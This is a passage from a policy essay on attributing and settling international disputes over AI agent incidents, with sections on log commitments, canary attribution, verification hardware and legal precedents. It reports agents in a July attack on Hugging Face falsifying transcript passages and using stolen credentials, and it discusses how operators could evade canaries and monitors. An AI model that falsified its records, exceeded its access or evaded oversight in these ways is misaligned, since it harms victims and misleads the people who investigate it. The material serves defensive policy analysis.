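The obvious evidence is the agent's log, which records the instructions it received and the commands it ran. B can check some of this against its own records. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions in July from logs on a code sandbox (an isolated space for running programs) that the agent had used. It then matched them with its own platform's logs, according to the company's explanation, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

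A forged log would have to match thousands of entries in the hospitals' systems. But an attacker knows what its own agent did, so it can leave the record of those actions unchanged and alter only the instruction at the top, replacing an order to disable hospitals with a harmless errand. B can't detect that change from its own records, so it needs proof that the instruction it is shown was already in the log at 02:00.

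A cryptographic commitment can supply it. A hash function turns any text into a short string, a kind of fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to find a second text with the same one. For each new log entry *e*, the developer computes

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, *e*).

Every fingerprint therefore depends on all the entries before it. If the developer deposits the latest fingerprint outside the country every few minutes, A can't alter an old entry without B noticing.

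The technique is old. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' work, traces it to time-stamping by Haber and Stornetta and to later schemes for computers that an intruder might take over. Newer designs arrange the fingerprints in a tree, which lets A prove that one entry belongs to the log without opening the rest. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs a proof of only three kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. A public system of this kind already protects billions of the certificates that identify websites, so the method works at a large scale, although using it for agents' logs is new.

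The fingerprints should be kept by someone outside the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud logging service protects logs against tampering only for customers who trust Amazon, which doesn't help if the operator is a party to the dispute. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that stays under its operator's control, and suggests outside time-stamping services or shared ledgers. A and B could use those, or ask State C to keep the fingerprints. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing, provided the developer mixes random characters into each entry so that nobody can guess its text. A rival would learn only that a system was running and how often it wrote to its log. The greater risk comes when A opens the entries, which could reveal the developer's instructions, its monitoring and the security holes its agent found.

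A commitment also doesn't guarantee that an entry was true when it was logged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined from the July attack, though all on a small scale. A government could plan a more thorough deception, logging an innocent task and giving the real order over the telephone, or running the whole attack on machines that nobody logs. Either method takes planning and fails if someone talks, so commitments should make forgery rarer, though no research has measured by how much.

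Genuine logs can be embarrassing, which is one more reason an innocent state might hesitate to open them. In June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Staff linked it to a test, and those on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A lying state could invent a similar mistake, but would find it hard to add one to a log whose fingerprints had been stored in State C since June.

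### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

A can offer evidence more quickly by telling B the exact second at which the developer stopped the agent. If A says 04:12:30 and B's defenders saw the intrusions end then, A has evidently found the right system. That makes it less likely that a third state was using A's network as cover. It does little to show whether the incident was an accident or an attack, since an attacker can stop its own agent just as easily, or stop one copy and keep another in reserve. B also learns how quickly A's government can reach into a developer's systems. A shouldn't delay the shutdown to arrange a better demonstration, because the hospitals are down until the agent stops.

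A could go further and take the whole model offline for every customer. But the company would bear most of the sunk cost, so even a government that had just attacked a hospital might be willing to do this.

Help with repairs is better evidence. A could give B a complete list of the passwords the agent stole, the machines it entered and any back doors it left. An honest state would lose little, while an attacker would give up access it worked to obtain. B can test every item on the list but can't know what A left out, so an attacker could disclose nine back doors and keep a tenth secret. A rival could also learn from the list which weaknesses the agent exploited, and A's own hospitals may run the same software. B should accept information but be wary of repair programs, which might open a new way in.

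In July, an offer of this kind helped establish who was responsible for an attack. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. This was how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

### Letting outsiders look

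A could also invite investigators B trusts. The closest precedent again comes from the July attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

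An attacker could show investigators some of the records and withhold the rest. METR's team noticed that its data were incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller set on the third visit, but a hostile host could have refused. There was also so much material that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR admits that while drafting it considered developers' willingness to invite outsiders, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, although it stands by its findings. Investigators who hope to be asked back are not fully independent, and the same would be true of a small neutral state that depends on A's goodwill.

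The first visit began 16 days after the attack ended, and the report came out almost four weeks after that. B's cabinet has until 08:00, so an inspection, like a formal inquiry, would come too late for that morning's decision, but it would help B with later ones, such as whether to lift sanctions. An inspection would also reveal more to a rival than the other kinds of evidence would. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Few governments would give a competitor's engineers that access, and B might ask for it partly to gather intelligence.

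### Tracing an agent to its operator

So far B has relied on A to volunteer something. Researchers have begun to work on technical attribution that starts with the victim. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult. The victim sees what the agent does but not whose account it runs on. The company that hosts the underlying model has records for every account but doesn't know which of its many sessions is attacking a hospital.

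Chocron and colleagues propose using a canary, a distinctive item planted where the agent will read it. B's defenders could put a file containing a meaningless but unique name on a hospital server. When the agent reads the file, it passes the name to the model, and the name enters the hosting company's log. An authorised body then asks the companies most likely to be hosting the model to search their logs from a short period for that name. When the operator made no effort to hide, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had planted in conversations and server responses.

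An operator who wants to hide can filter out odd strings before they reach the model, so the researchers also tested canaries based on meaning, such as the tone of a conversation or the purpose and layout of a web page. They planted five at a time and counted a session as a match if the search found three of them in a conversation, or four in the other two settings.

| Where they planted the canaries | Found, no evasion | Found after the operator reworded all input | Found after the operator rewrote known canary types | Unrelated sessions that matched |
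|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters in a real search because, if 10,000 sessions were active at the time and 3.6 per cent matched by chance, the company would have 360 wrong candidates besides the right one. Stricter settings reduce this number but miss more of the real cases. The hacking figure is also based on only 150 unrelated sessions. B wouldn't need this second method for an agent that has simply escaped, because a unique file name would be enough.

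The method has three limits that matter between governments. B has to act while the agent is still reading things. A company must host the model, so the method doesn't work on an intelligence service that runs its own. The company also has to search honestly, which A's government could forbid. Even a correct match identifies an account but doesn't reveal the motive. Still, if A's developer can tell B the name of a file that B planted ten minutes earlier, B knows that the developer has found the right agent.

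Others prefer to give agents identities from the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends unique identifiers and time-limited credentials that an agent cannot pass on. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an agent can be linked to a person or company without making the link public. A's contact point could hold the list and look up a number when B asked. But an agent that breaks into a hospital may not use its own credentials. The agents in the July attack used exposed credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users, and a hasty investigator might have blamed those users. Victims also revise their first accounts. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face issued a correction on 30 July, two weeks after its first disclosure, to what it had said about third parties.

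### Checking claims between rivals

Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors could distinguish types of missile by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable physical measurement that experts on both sides accept. Methods for reading a model's internal workings aren't mature enough to substitute for one.

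Researchers have focused on checking computers and records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 20 ways to check, without exposing company or state secrets, whether large-scale AI work follows agreed rules, and combines them into six layers.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check in detail. A device sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It scrubs the places where the operator could hide a message, such as spare fields and the timing of data packets, then hashes the contents and sends the other government only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and, if the other government later challenges a hash, must produce the matching data in a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the challenger.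 Neither government has to trust the other's chips, because optical splitters give both a copy of the same signal.

The other side doesn't need to check every record. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and it checks *k* at random, it finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks will find a false one 96 per cent of the time. Random checks suit a treaty, where cheating would probably leave many false records. After an incident, the only false record may be the instruction that started it. If that record is one of a million, 3,200 random checks have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it, so B should instead challenge every record from the period before 02:00.

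Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested a physical version. Their design also assumes that someone watches the building for hidden transmitters, and an operator could still hide data in a model's answers. They estimate that up to 40 megabits a second could leak this way from a data centre with 200,000 chips, enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days. Hidden messages going in matter more for B. The design does not limit them, so an order to attack a hospital could arrive disguised as an ordinary user's request.

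*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and says that deliberate concealment needs more study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is more hopeful, because physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But inspections must be agreed in advance, and all this work is about compliance with a treaty, while A and B have only an incident channel. Of these methods, outside log commitments are probably the most realistic for them, because they need no inspectors or new hardware.

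### Cover for real attackers

If B publishes the evidence that would convince it an incident was an accident, an intelligence service in A will know what to prepare and could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. Suppose attackers learn to produce all of that evidence 60 per cent of the time instead of 10, while honest states still produce it 90 per cent of the time. After seeing the evidence, B would put the chance of an attack at 22 per cent, nearly as high as after the bare claim.

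The usual reply is that B can compare claims over time. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) proved that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even if talk is free and only one side knows the facts. B can also see where the accidents happen. An escaped agent has no reason to prefer targets that are useful to A's government. Suppose one in five real accidents hits such a target by chance, while four in five disguised attacks do. B initially sees a 5 per cent probability that A is disguising attacks as accidents, and then three reported accidents in a row hit useful targets. Each one multiplies the odds of disguise by four, so they rise from 1:19 to about 3.4:1, a probability of 77 per cent.

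These numbers are also invented, and a careful attacker could lower them by staging a few accidents that gain it nothing between its attacks. It could also spread its attacks over several countries so that each saw only one, which is a good reason for states to pool their records. The reply is weakest against a government that plans a single large attack. Such a government might behave honestly for years to make its one false claim more convincing.

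B can make the excuse of an accident less valuable by expecting A to stop the agent, help with repairs and pay for the damage whether or not anyone meant to cause it. An attacker that claimed an accident would still avoid retaliation, but it would have to cover the hospitals' losses.

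## Settling the dispute after an incident

Suppose B's cabinet decides at 08:00 not to retaliate. B still wants money for its hospitals and an account of what went wrong, but no court has automatic power to order A to provide either. Article 33 of the United Nations Charter requires states whose dispute could endanger peace to try negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, regional bodies or "other peaceful means of their own choice". A must therefore try to settle, but it can reject any particular method that B proposes.

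| Method | What it produces | What A must agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | A deal that the two governments write themselves | The talks, then every term |
| Enquiry, or fact-finding | A report on what happened | The investigators, their questions and their access to evidence |
| Mediation | A third party's help in reaching a deal | The mediator, then every term |
| Conciliation | A commission's recommended terms | The commission, then its recommendations |
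| Arbitration | A binding award | The question and the way of choosing arbitrators |
| Judicial settlement | A binding judgment | The court's jurisdiction |

States can skip methods or combine them, and they can consent in advance. They can accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, in four ways (Tomuschat, 2019). Two states can sign a special agreement about one dispute, or a treaty between them may already send disputes to the Court. Each may have made a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction, or the accused state can accept after the other has filed a case. Neither the United States nor China has a general declaration in force, so an AI case between them would need one of the other routes. Even advance consent can fail, as it did at the World Trade Organization when the United States blocked appointments to the appeals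 body.

The Security Council may investigate a dispute without the parties' consent under Article 34 of the UN Charter, but a permanent member can usually veto a resolution. If A is a permanent member or has a close ally among them, B can't count on the Council to act.

### Two navies that met every year

Regular consultation can settle some disputes without going to court. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships, requires surveillance vessels to keep a safe distance, and normally calls for three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. Each navy reports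 incidents through the naval attaché at its embassy, and delegations meet once a year to review them.

*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the meetings survived a severe test in 1980. That April, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May, and Pentagon officials had already thought of moving it to Vienna. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow, where their hosts kept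 reminding them that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan, but they declined the usual lavish outings.

John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said the number of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman ran one of the two navies, so he was not neutral, but a general thaw does not explain the improvement because relations had been poor for years. Other governments copied the model. European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such an agreement. American and Russian delegations were still meeting in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's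 *INCSEA 2019 Statement*.

Two conditions behind this record may be missing for AI. First, each navy had ships within the other's reach, so both gained from restraint, whereas B may have no agents that could harm A. Second, the officers in the talks commanded the ships, but A's officials do not run the developer's agents. An annual AI review would therefore achieve little unless A could make the developer change something afterwards.

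Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for autonomous weapons and vehicles in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The agreement would set rules for how uncrewed military ships and aircraft behave near those of other countries. States would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their armed forces would consult about incidents, possibly over a hotline. The main attraction of rules about behavior is that outsiders can see what a drone does even though they can't inspect its program. Horowitz and Scharre suggest, for example, that states declare that their drones will never fire first but will return fire. If every state did so, none would gain by shooting at another's drone.

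Horowitz and Scharre admit that such rules break down when violating them brings an advantage. Submarines in the First World War could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so their commanders abandoned them. The United States and China also signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against copying the 1972 text for China, partly because international collision rules now cover many of the same situations and partly because of what it describes as a series of broken promises by China in the South China Sea. But CNAS notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, cited the 1972 agreement in 2020 when he called for confidence-building measures with the United States.

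The proposal has been studied but not signed. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave the think tank $100,000 to examine the proposal's feasibility. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one participant in the resulting workshop thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all previous years combined. In March 2026, Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* still described the agreement as a possibility.

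It would not cover the hospital case, because a private company runs the agent, but A and B could borrow the idea of judging visible behaviour. They could agree that no agent run from either country may enter a hospital's network without permission, whatever its instructions. B could then establish a breach from its own logs, and the two sides could go straight to arguing about causes and costs.

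### Five admirals and some fishing boats

In October 1904 Russia was at war with Japan, and its Baltic fleet was crossing the North Sea on the way to the Far East. The commander, Admiral Rozhdestvensky, had heard repeated rumours of Japanese torpedo boats. The commissioners' report, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905), describes what followed. On the evening of the 21st a transport ship, the Kamchatka, fell behind with engine trouble, fired at a Swedish vessel and others, and radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it "on all sides". Rozhdestvensky ordered his ships to redouble their vigilance.

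At about one in the morning his division reached some thirty British trawlers fishing on the Dogger Bank. The fishermen sent up a green rocket, their usual signal for which way to trawl, and it alarmed the Russian officers. Lookouts then took another vessel for a torpedo boat, and the division opened fire. Over ten to twelve minutes, its fire killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler and damaged five. It also hit a Russian cruiser, the Aurora. Another Russian division had passed the same trawlers a little earlier, turned a searchlight on them, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

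France suggested an international commission of inquiry, a procedure set out in an 1899 Hague convention, and both governments accepted. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, they signed the agreement on 25 November, and the commission reported on 26 February 1905, about four months after the shooting. Its five members were admirals from Britain, Russia, the United States, France and Austria. Most inquiries only establish the facts, but the two governments also asked this one to determine responsibility and the degree of blame.

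The admirals agreed unanimously that the fishing boats had done nothing hostile. A majority found that no torpedo boats had been nearby, that opening fire was not justifiable and that Rozhdestvensky was responsible. The Russian member disagreed and insisted that suspicious vessels had provoked the fire. The majority also regretted that Rozhdestvensky had not told the authorities, as he passed through the Strait of Dover, that the trawlers needed help. All five nevertheless accepted that he had tried to protect any boat he recognised as a trawler. The admirals ended their report by declaring that their findings did not discredit his military qualities or his humanity.

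That ending annoyed some British newspapers. The Daily Express called the report "political, not judicial", and the Chronicle said that England had won on the facts and Russia on the conclusions, according to Papers Past's *The Russian Outrage*. But this split probably made a settlement possible. Britain got a finding that its fishermen were innocent, and Russia kept its admiral's honour, accepted the report and paid about $300,000 in damages. The process could easily have gone wrong, because an alleged leak before publication suggested a verdict against Britain. Public anger then became almost as dangerous as in the first days after the shooting, according to Papers Past's *The North Sea Outrage*.

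An inquiry into an AI incident could copy much of this. If the commission had one member from A, one from B and three outsiders, A could record a dissent but not stop the report. Engineers could compare the escaped agent's run with others in which the same model reached a similar network and turned back, much as the admirals could compare two Russian divisions. The inquiry would take months, but A could propose it within minutes, and if it did so before 08:00, B's ministers would have something to announce other than a strike.

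The evidence would be harder to obtain than in 1905, when many of the witnesses were British and free to testify. Most of the evidence about an agent is in A, so A would have to promise access to the developer's logs and staff as well as agree to the inquiry. Russia also never denied that the ships were Russian. The admirals had to explain why a known fleet had fired, so we can learn little from their success about cases in which nobody knows who operated the system.

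### A satellite and an airliner

The Dogger Bank commission did not set the amount Russia paid. Two later cases show how states bargain over compensation when a treaty makes one of them liable and when no treaty does.

| | Cosmos 954 | Iran Air Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 | An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people |
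| Main legal basis | A convention that makes the launching state liable without fault | A case at the International Court of Justice, whose jurisdiction Washington contested |
| Time to settlement | 3 years and 2 months | 7 years and 7 months |
| Payment | C$3m of the C$6.04m claimed | $61.8m for the victims' heirs, within a package of $131.8m |
| Admission of liability | None | None |

Canada relied mainly on the 1972 Space Liability Convention, under which a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage its space object does on the ground. Canada therefore had to show only that the debris was Soviet and had caused the damage. In its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada also complained that Moscow had given no warning that the satellite was about to come down. Canadian officials asked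 urgent questions about the reactor on the day of the crash, but the most useful answers arrived 127 days later, in a note dated 31 May. Canada argued that the delay had made it harder to limit the damage. B could make the same argument if A held back answers in the hospital case.

The search and clean-up cost nearly C$14m, but Canada claimed only the additional expense, leaving out wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway. According to Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, the two sides met three times in 1980 and settled in April 1981 for half the claim, without express acknowledgement of liability. The settlement mentions neither the Liability Convention nor fault. *The “Liability Convention” in a Clash with Practice* concludes that the two governments did not really apply the convention. IGI Global notes that this is the only claim any state has filed under it, so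 the evidence for absolute liability comes from one case, which ended in an ambiguous settlement.

Iran had no such convention. It took the United States to the International Court of Justice in May 1989, and the United States filed preliminary objections in March 1991, according to the Court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*. The judges never ruled on them, because the two governments settled in February 1996. In the Court's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States recognises "a terrible human tragedy" and expresses deep regret, but does not admit liability. The agreement also bars its use as a legal precedent. The heirs of 248 Iranian victims were to share $61.8m, an average of about $249,000 per victim.

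The other $70m settled Iranian claims over frozen bank assets, which were unrelated to the airliner and were before a separate tribunal in The Hague. Linking the two matters gave the negotiators more to trade, and the money for the families could be presented publicly as part of a wider financial settlement. Neither government trusted the other to go first, so they arranged to do everything at one meeting. The United States would pay and hand over the banks' confirmations while both sides asked for the cases to be ended, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996). The International Court of Justice (1996) removed the case from its list on 22 February, the same day the tribunal issued its award.

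A simple calculation shows why victims accept such terms. In an invented example, B can document losses of $20m. Its lawyers see a 30 per cent chance that a court would have jurisdiction and, if so, a 50 per cent chance of winning. The claim is then worth

0.3 × 0.5 × $20m = $3m,

before legal fees and years of waiting. B should probably take $4m and an expression of regret. If a treaty made A liable without fault and gave B a tribunal, both chances might be 90 per cent, and the claim would be worth $16.2m. Canada's experience suggests some caution about the second figure. Under the space convention either side can demand a claims commission, but its decision binds them only if both have agreed to that, and otherwise it is a recommendation.

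The convention is the obvious model for an AI treaty because it applies to private launches as well as government ones. But few states launch satellites, and a piece of debris usually has an identifiable owner, whereas millions of people run AI agents. A government might accept absolute liability for a handful of registered launches but refuse it for everything that anyone in the country does with a model.

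### When a developer's act becomes the state's

Without such a treaty, B has to show that A itself broke international law. It must first show that the conduct is legally attributable to A. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the usual tests for this in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army, and of bodies to which its law gives governmental powers. It is also responsible for the conduct of private persons when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

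A commercial developer whose agent escapes during an ordinary job meets none of these tests. That would not change if A had licensed or subsidised the company or given it a military contract, unless A directed the operation that caused the harm. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that American money, weapons and training for rebels in Nicaragua were not enough to attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility* warns that a state may therefore finance harmful AI operations, or profit from them, and still avoid responsibility.

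Now suppose that A's intelligence service ran the agent, and the agent went further than the service's officers wanted. States are normally responsible for officials who exceed their orders, but legal scholars disagree about whether the same applies to software. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports Jaemin Lee's view that the matter is unsettled, because a system might become so autonomous that it would be hard to blame a creator who neither knew of its actions nor controlled them. The article argues that existing rules on direct and indirect attribution are sufficient. That seems the better view, since otherwise a government could reduce its responsibility by giving its agents more freedom.

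### The duty to control one's territory

A may owe B something even if the developer's act does not count as A's own. The leading case is Corfu Channel. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched that coast closely, must have known of the minefield, and had warned nobody. The judges wrote that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Lawyers call the effort this requires due diligence, which means that a state must take reasonable steps but doesn't have to succeed.

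The judges would not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. But they allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, because a victim can seldom collect direct proof on another state's territory. B would need the same allowance for logs it cannot see. The judges also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sending minesweepers into the channel to secure evidence. The same objection could apply if B's security service broke into the developer's computers to look for proof.

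Trail Smelter is closer to the hospital case because a company caused the harm. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged crops in Washington State, and an arbitral tribunal held Canada liable. As Schwartz and Berlin explain, the tribunal found that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence is clear. It also set conditions for running the smelter in future, much as a tribunal today might require a developer to monitor its agents. However, Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the tribunal relied heavily on American cases because no international decision directly addressed the issue.

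For AI agents, at least three points remain in dispute.

The first is whether the duty binds states online. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups, says only that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care over agents developed and deployed on their territory. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to treat due diligence as a general legal obligation. Its position matters more than most because many of the strongest agents run there.

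States also disagree about how much a government must know before the duty applies. In the hospital example, if A's officials could have stopped the agent after the developer called A's duty desk but did nothing, B has a good claim for the damage that followed the call. For damage before the call, B would have to argue that A should have required better monitoring. If the duty depends on actual knowledge alone, a government can protect itself by not asking its developers questions. A due diligence rule for AI would therefore have to require some minimum supervision.

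Foreseeability is the remaining problem. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, which requires a link direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. The developer's decision to run the agent was a factual cause of the hospital's failure. A would reply that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, but that reply is weaker than it was a few years ago, before the Hugging Face break-in and the Medicare breach. A court need only ask whether A could foresee that an agent with these tools and weak supervision might enter somebody's network, not whether A could foresee an attack on this hospital.

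### What B can claim and where A can refuse

| B's claim | What B has to show | A's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| A attacked the hospitals | A's organs ran or directed the agent | "A private company ran it, and you cannot prove otherwise" |
| A failed to prevent or stop the harm | A knew, or should have known, and could have acted | "We learned of it at 04:00 and acted, and the duty is not binding anyway" |
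| A must pay regardless of fault | A treaty that makes A liable | "We have signed no such treaty" |
| A should pay as a gesture | The losses | "We regret the incident, but the company should pay" |
| The developer must pay the hospitals | Fault or liability under national law | "Our courts are open" |

B should first ask A to preserve the evidence. Logs may be deleted on a routine schedule, while an agreement on who pays can wait. A can hardly refuse the request openly without looking guilty, but it can delay.

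Next, B would list its losses. Canada's claim suggests that B should leave out salaries the hospitals would have paid anyway and include overtime, emergency equipment and the cost of rebuilding systems. Deaths are harder to claim for, because B must show that a patient would have lived if the scanners had worked. A will contest each case and may want medical records, which B cannot easily hand over.

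B could then propose an inquiry. A may agree to independent investigators but refuse them the developer's internal records, citing trade secrets or national security. If the two governments cannot agree, a mediator such as State C could look for terms both can accept. A can reject those terms, and it can also refuse arbitration or a court case. Albania accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction by letter after Britain had filed its case. Few governments have done the same since, and Albania did not settle the compensation the court ordered until the 1990s.

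The hospitals could meanwhile sue the developer. The Partnership on AI notes that international law does not bind companies directly, so the hospitals would have to rely on national law. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports that a brief from a professional society of computer scientists found no case law that determines which company in the chain is responsible when an agent does harm. If the developer has offices or customers in B, a judgment from B's courts may be enough to make it pay. If not, the hospitals must persuade A's courts to enforce the judgment or start again there. If the hospitals are private, A can also insist that they try its courts before B's government takes up their claims.

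The easiest settlement to reach is therefore a payment with an expression of regret but no admission of responsibility, perhaps funded by the developer. This way A avoids setting a precedent, and B's hospitals are paid within years rather than decades. But B may get no finding about what went wrong, and other countries using the same agent would then learn nothing from the incident. B could partly address this by requiring a technical report as part of the settlement.

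If A refuses every means of settling the dispute, B has few lawful ways to force it to settle. Just Security notes that international law has no central enforcement. B may always respond with unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cancelling talks. It may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its obligations to A, such as suspending part of a trade agreement. But countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has broken the law. If an inquiry later finds that A's government did all it reasonably could, B will owe A compensation for the countermeasures.

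## What third-party mediators do, and what they want

If A won't go to court and B doesn't want to risk taking countermeasures, State C may still be able to bring them to a settlement. Mediators have been involved in about a third of international crises since the First World War. *Mediating complex crises* (Beardsley, Quinn and Wilkenfeld, 2019) finds that mediation has become rarer in recent years but is more likely in crises that involve both states and other actors. An escaped agent run by a private developer would cause that kind of crisis.

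Researchers usually distinguish three styles of mediation. In facilitation, C carries messages or hosts talks, the good offices described earlier. In formulation, C drafts terms. In manipulation, a neutral label in this literature, C offers rewards or threatens penalties to change what the parties stand to gain or lose. C could use all three in the hospital example. At 04:00 it could pass B's questions to A. A month later it could suggest that the developer pay into a fund for the hospitals while engineers examine the logs. If A still refused, C could threaten to ban the developer's products in its own country.

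### Quick agreements and lasting calm

*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) compared the styles using data for 1918 to 2001 from the International Crisis Behavior project, a database of crises between states. It looked at whether a crisis ended in a formal agreement, whether the mediator helped to wind it down, and whether tension fell afterwards. Manipulation had the strongest effect on the first two outcomes, while facilitation did most to reduce tension afterwards. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined the historical data with experiments on human participants, and also found that manipulation worked better than facilitation for managing a crisis.

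Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, explains that agreements made under pressure may not last because the mediator's artificial incentives fade as its influence declines and the parties' demands change. Suppose a settlement is worth $7m to B, which would normally hold out for $10m. The mediator, C, adds $4m in aid spread over several years, so B signs. Two years later a new government in C cancels the rest of the aid, and B is left with a deal it would have rejected without the aid.

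In *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (2013), Beardsley's worst case of mediation by pressure is Rwanda, where outside pressure and the promise of a peacekeeping force produced the Arusha Accords of 1993. The force was weak and slow to arrive, and extremist militias prepared the genocide of 1994 in the meantime. In Bosnia, NATO bombing and Richard Holbrooke's heavy-handed diplomacy ended a war that gentler mediators had failed to stop, although the country is still fragile. Martti Ahtisaari had nothing to threaten or offer when he mediated between Indonesia and the rebels in Aceh, but the 2004 tsunami and Indonesian military gains had already made both sides readier to settle. Beardsley's rule of thumb is to use pressure only to stop mass bloodshed that is under way or imminent.

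For B and A, this suggests that C could reasonably use pressure before 08:00 to prevent a strike, but should use much less during the months of bargaining over money. A single payment is also less vulnerable to the problem Beardsley describes than a promise to monitor agents for ten years, because A can't take back money the hospitals have already spent.

Other research reaches similar conclusions, with some differences about the long run. Quinn, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2013), in *Crisis managers but not conflict resolvers*, studied ethnic conflicts within African states and found that mediators, especially intrusive ones, were good at managing crises but had no significant effect on whether violence returned. According to a Swedish research review, EBA (2017), coercive mediation brings faster agreements, though some scholars consider them less durable. Nearly all of this research concerns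 wars and armed crises, so it is more relevant to the danger of retaliation than to a compensation claim.

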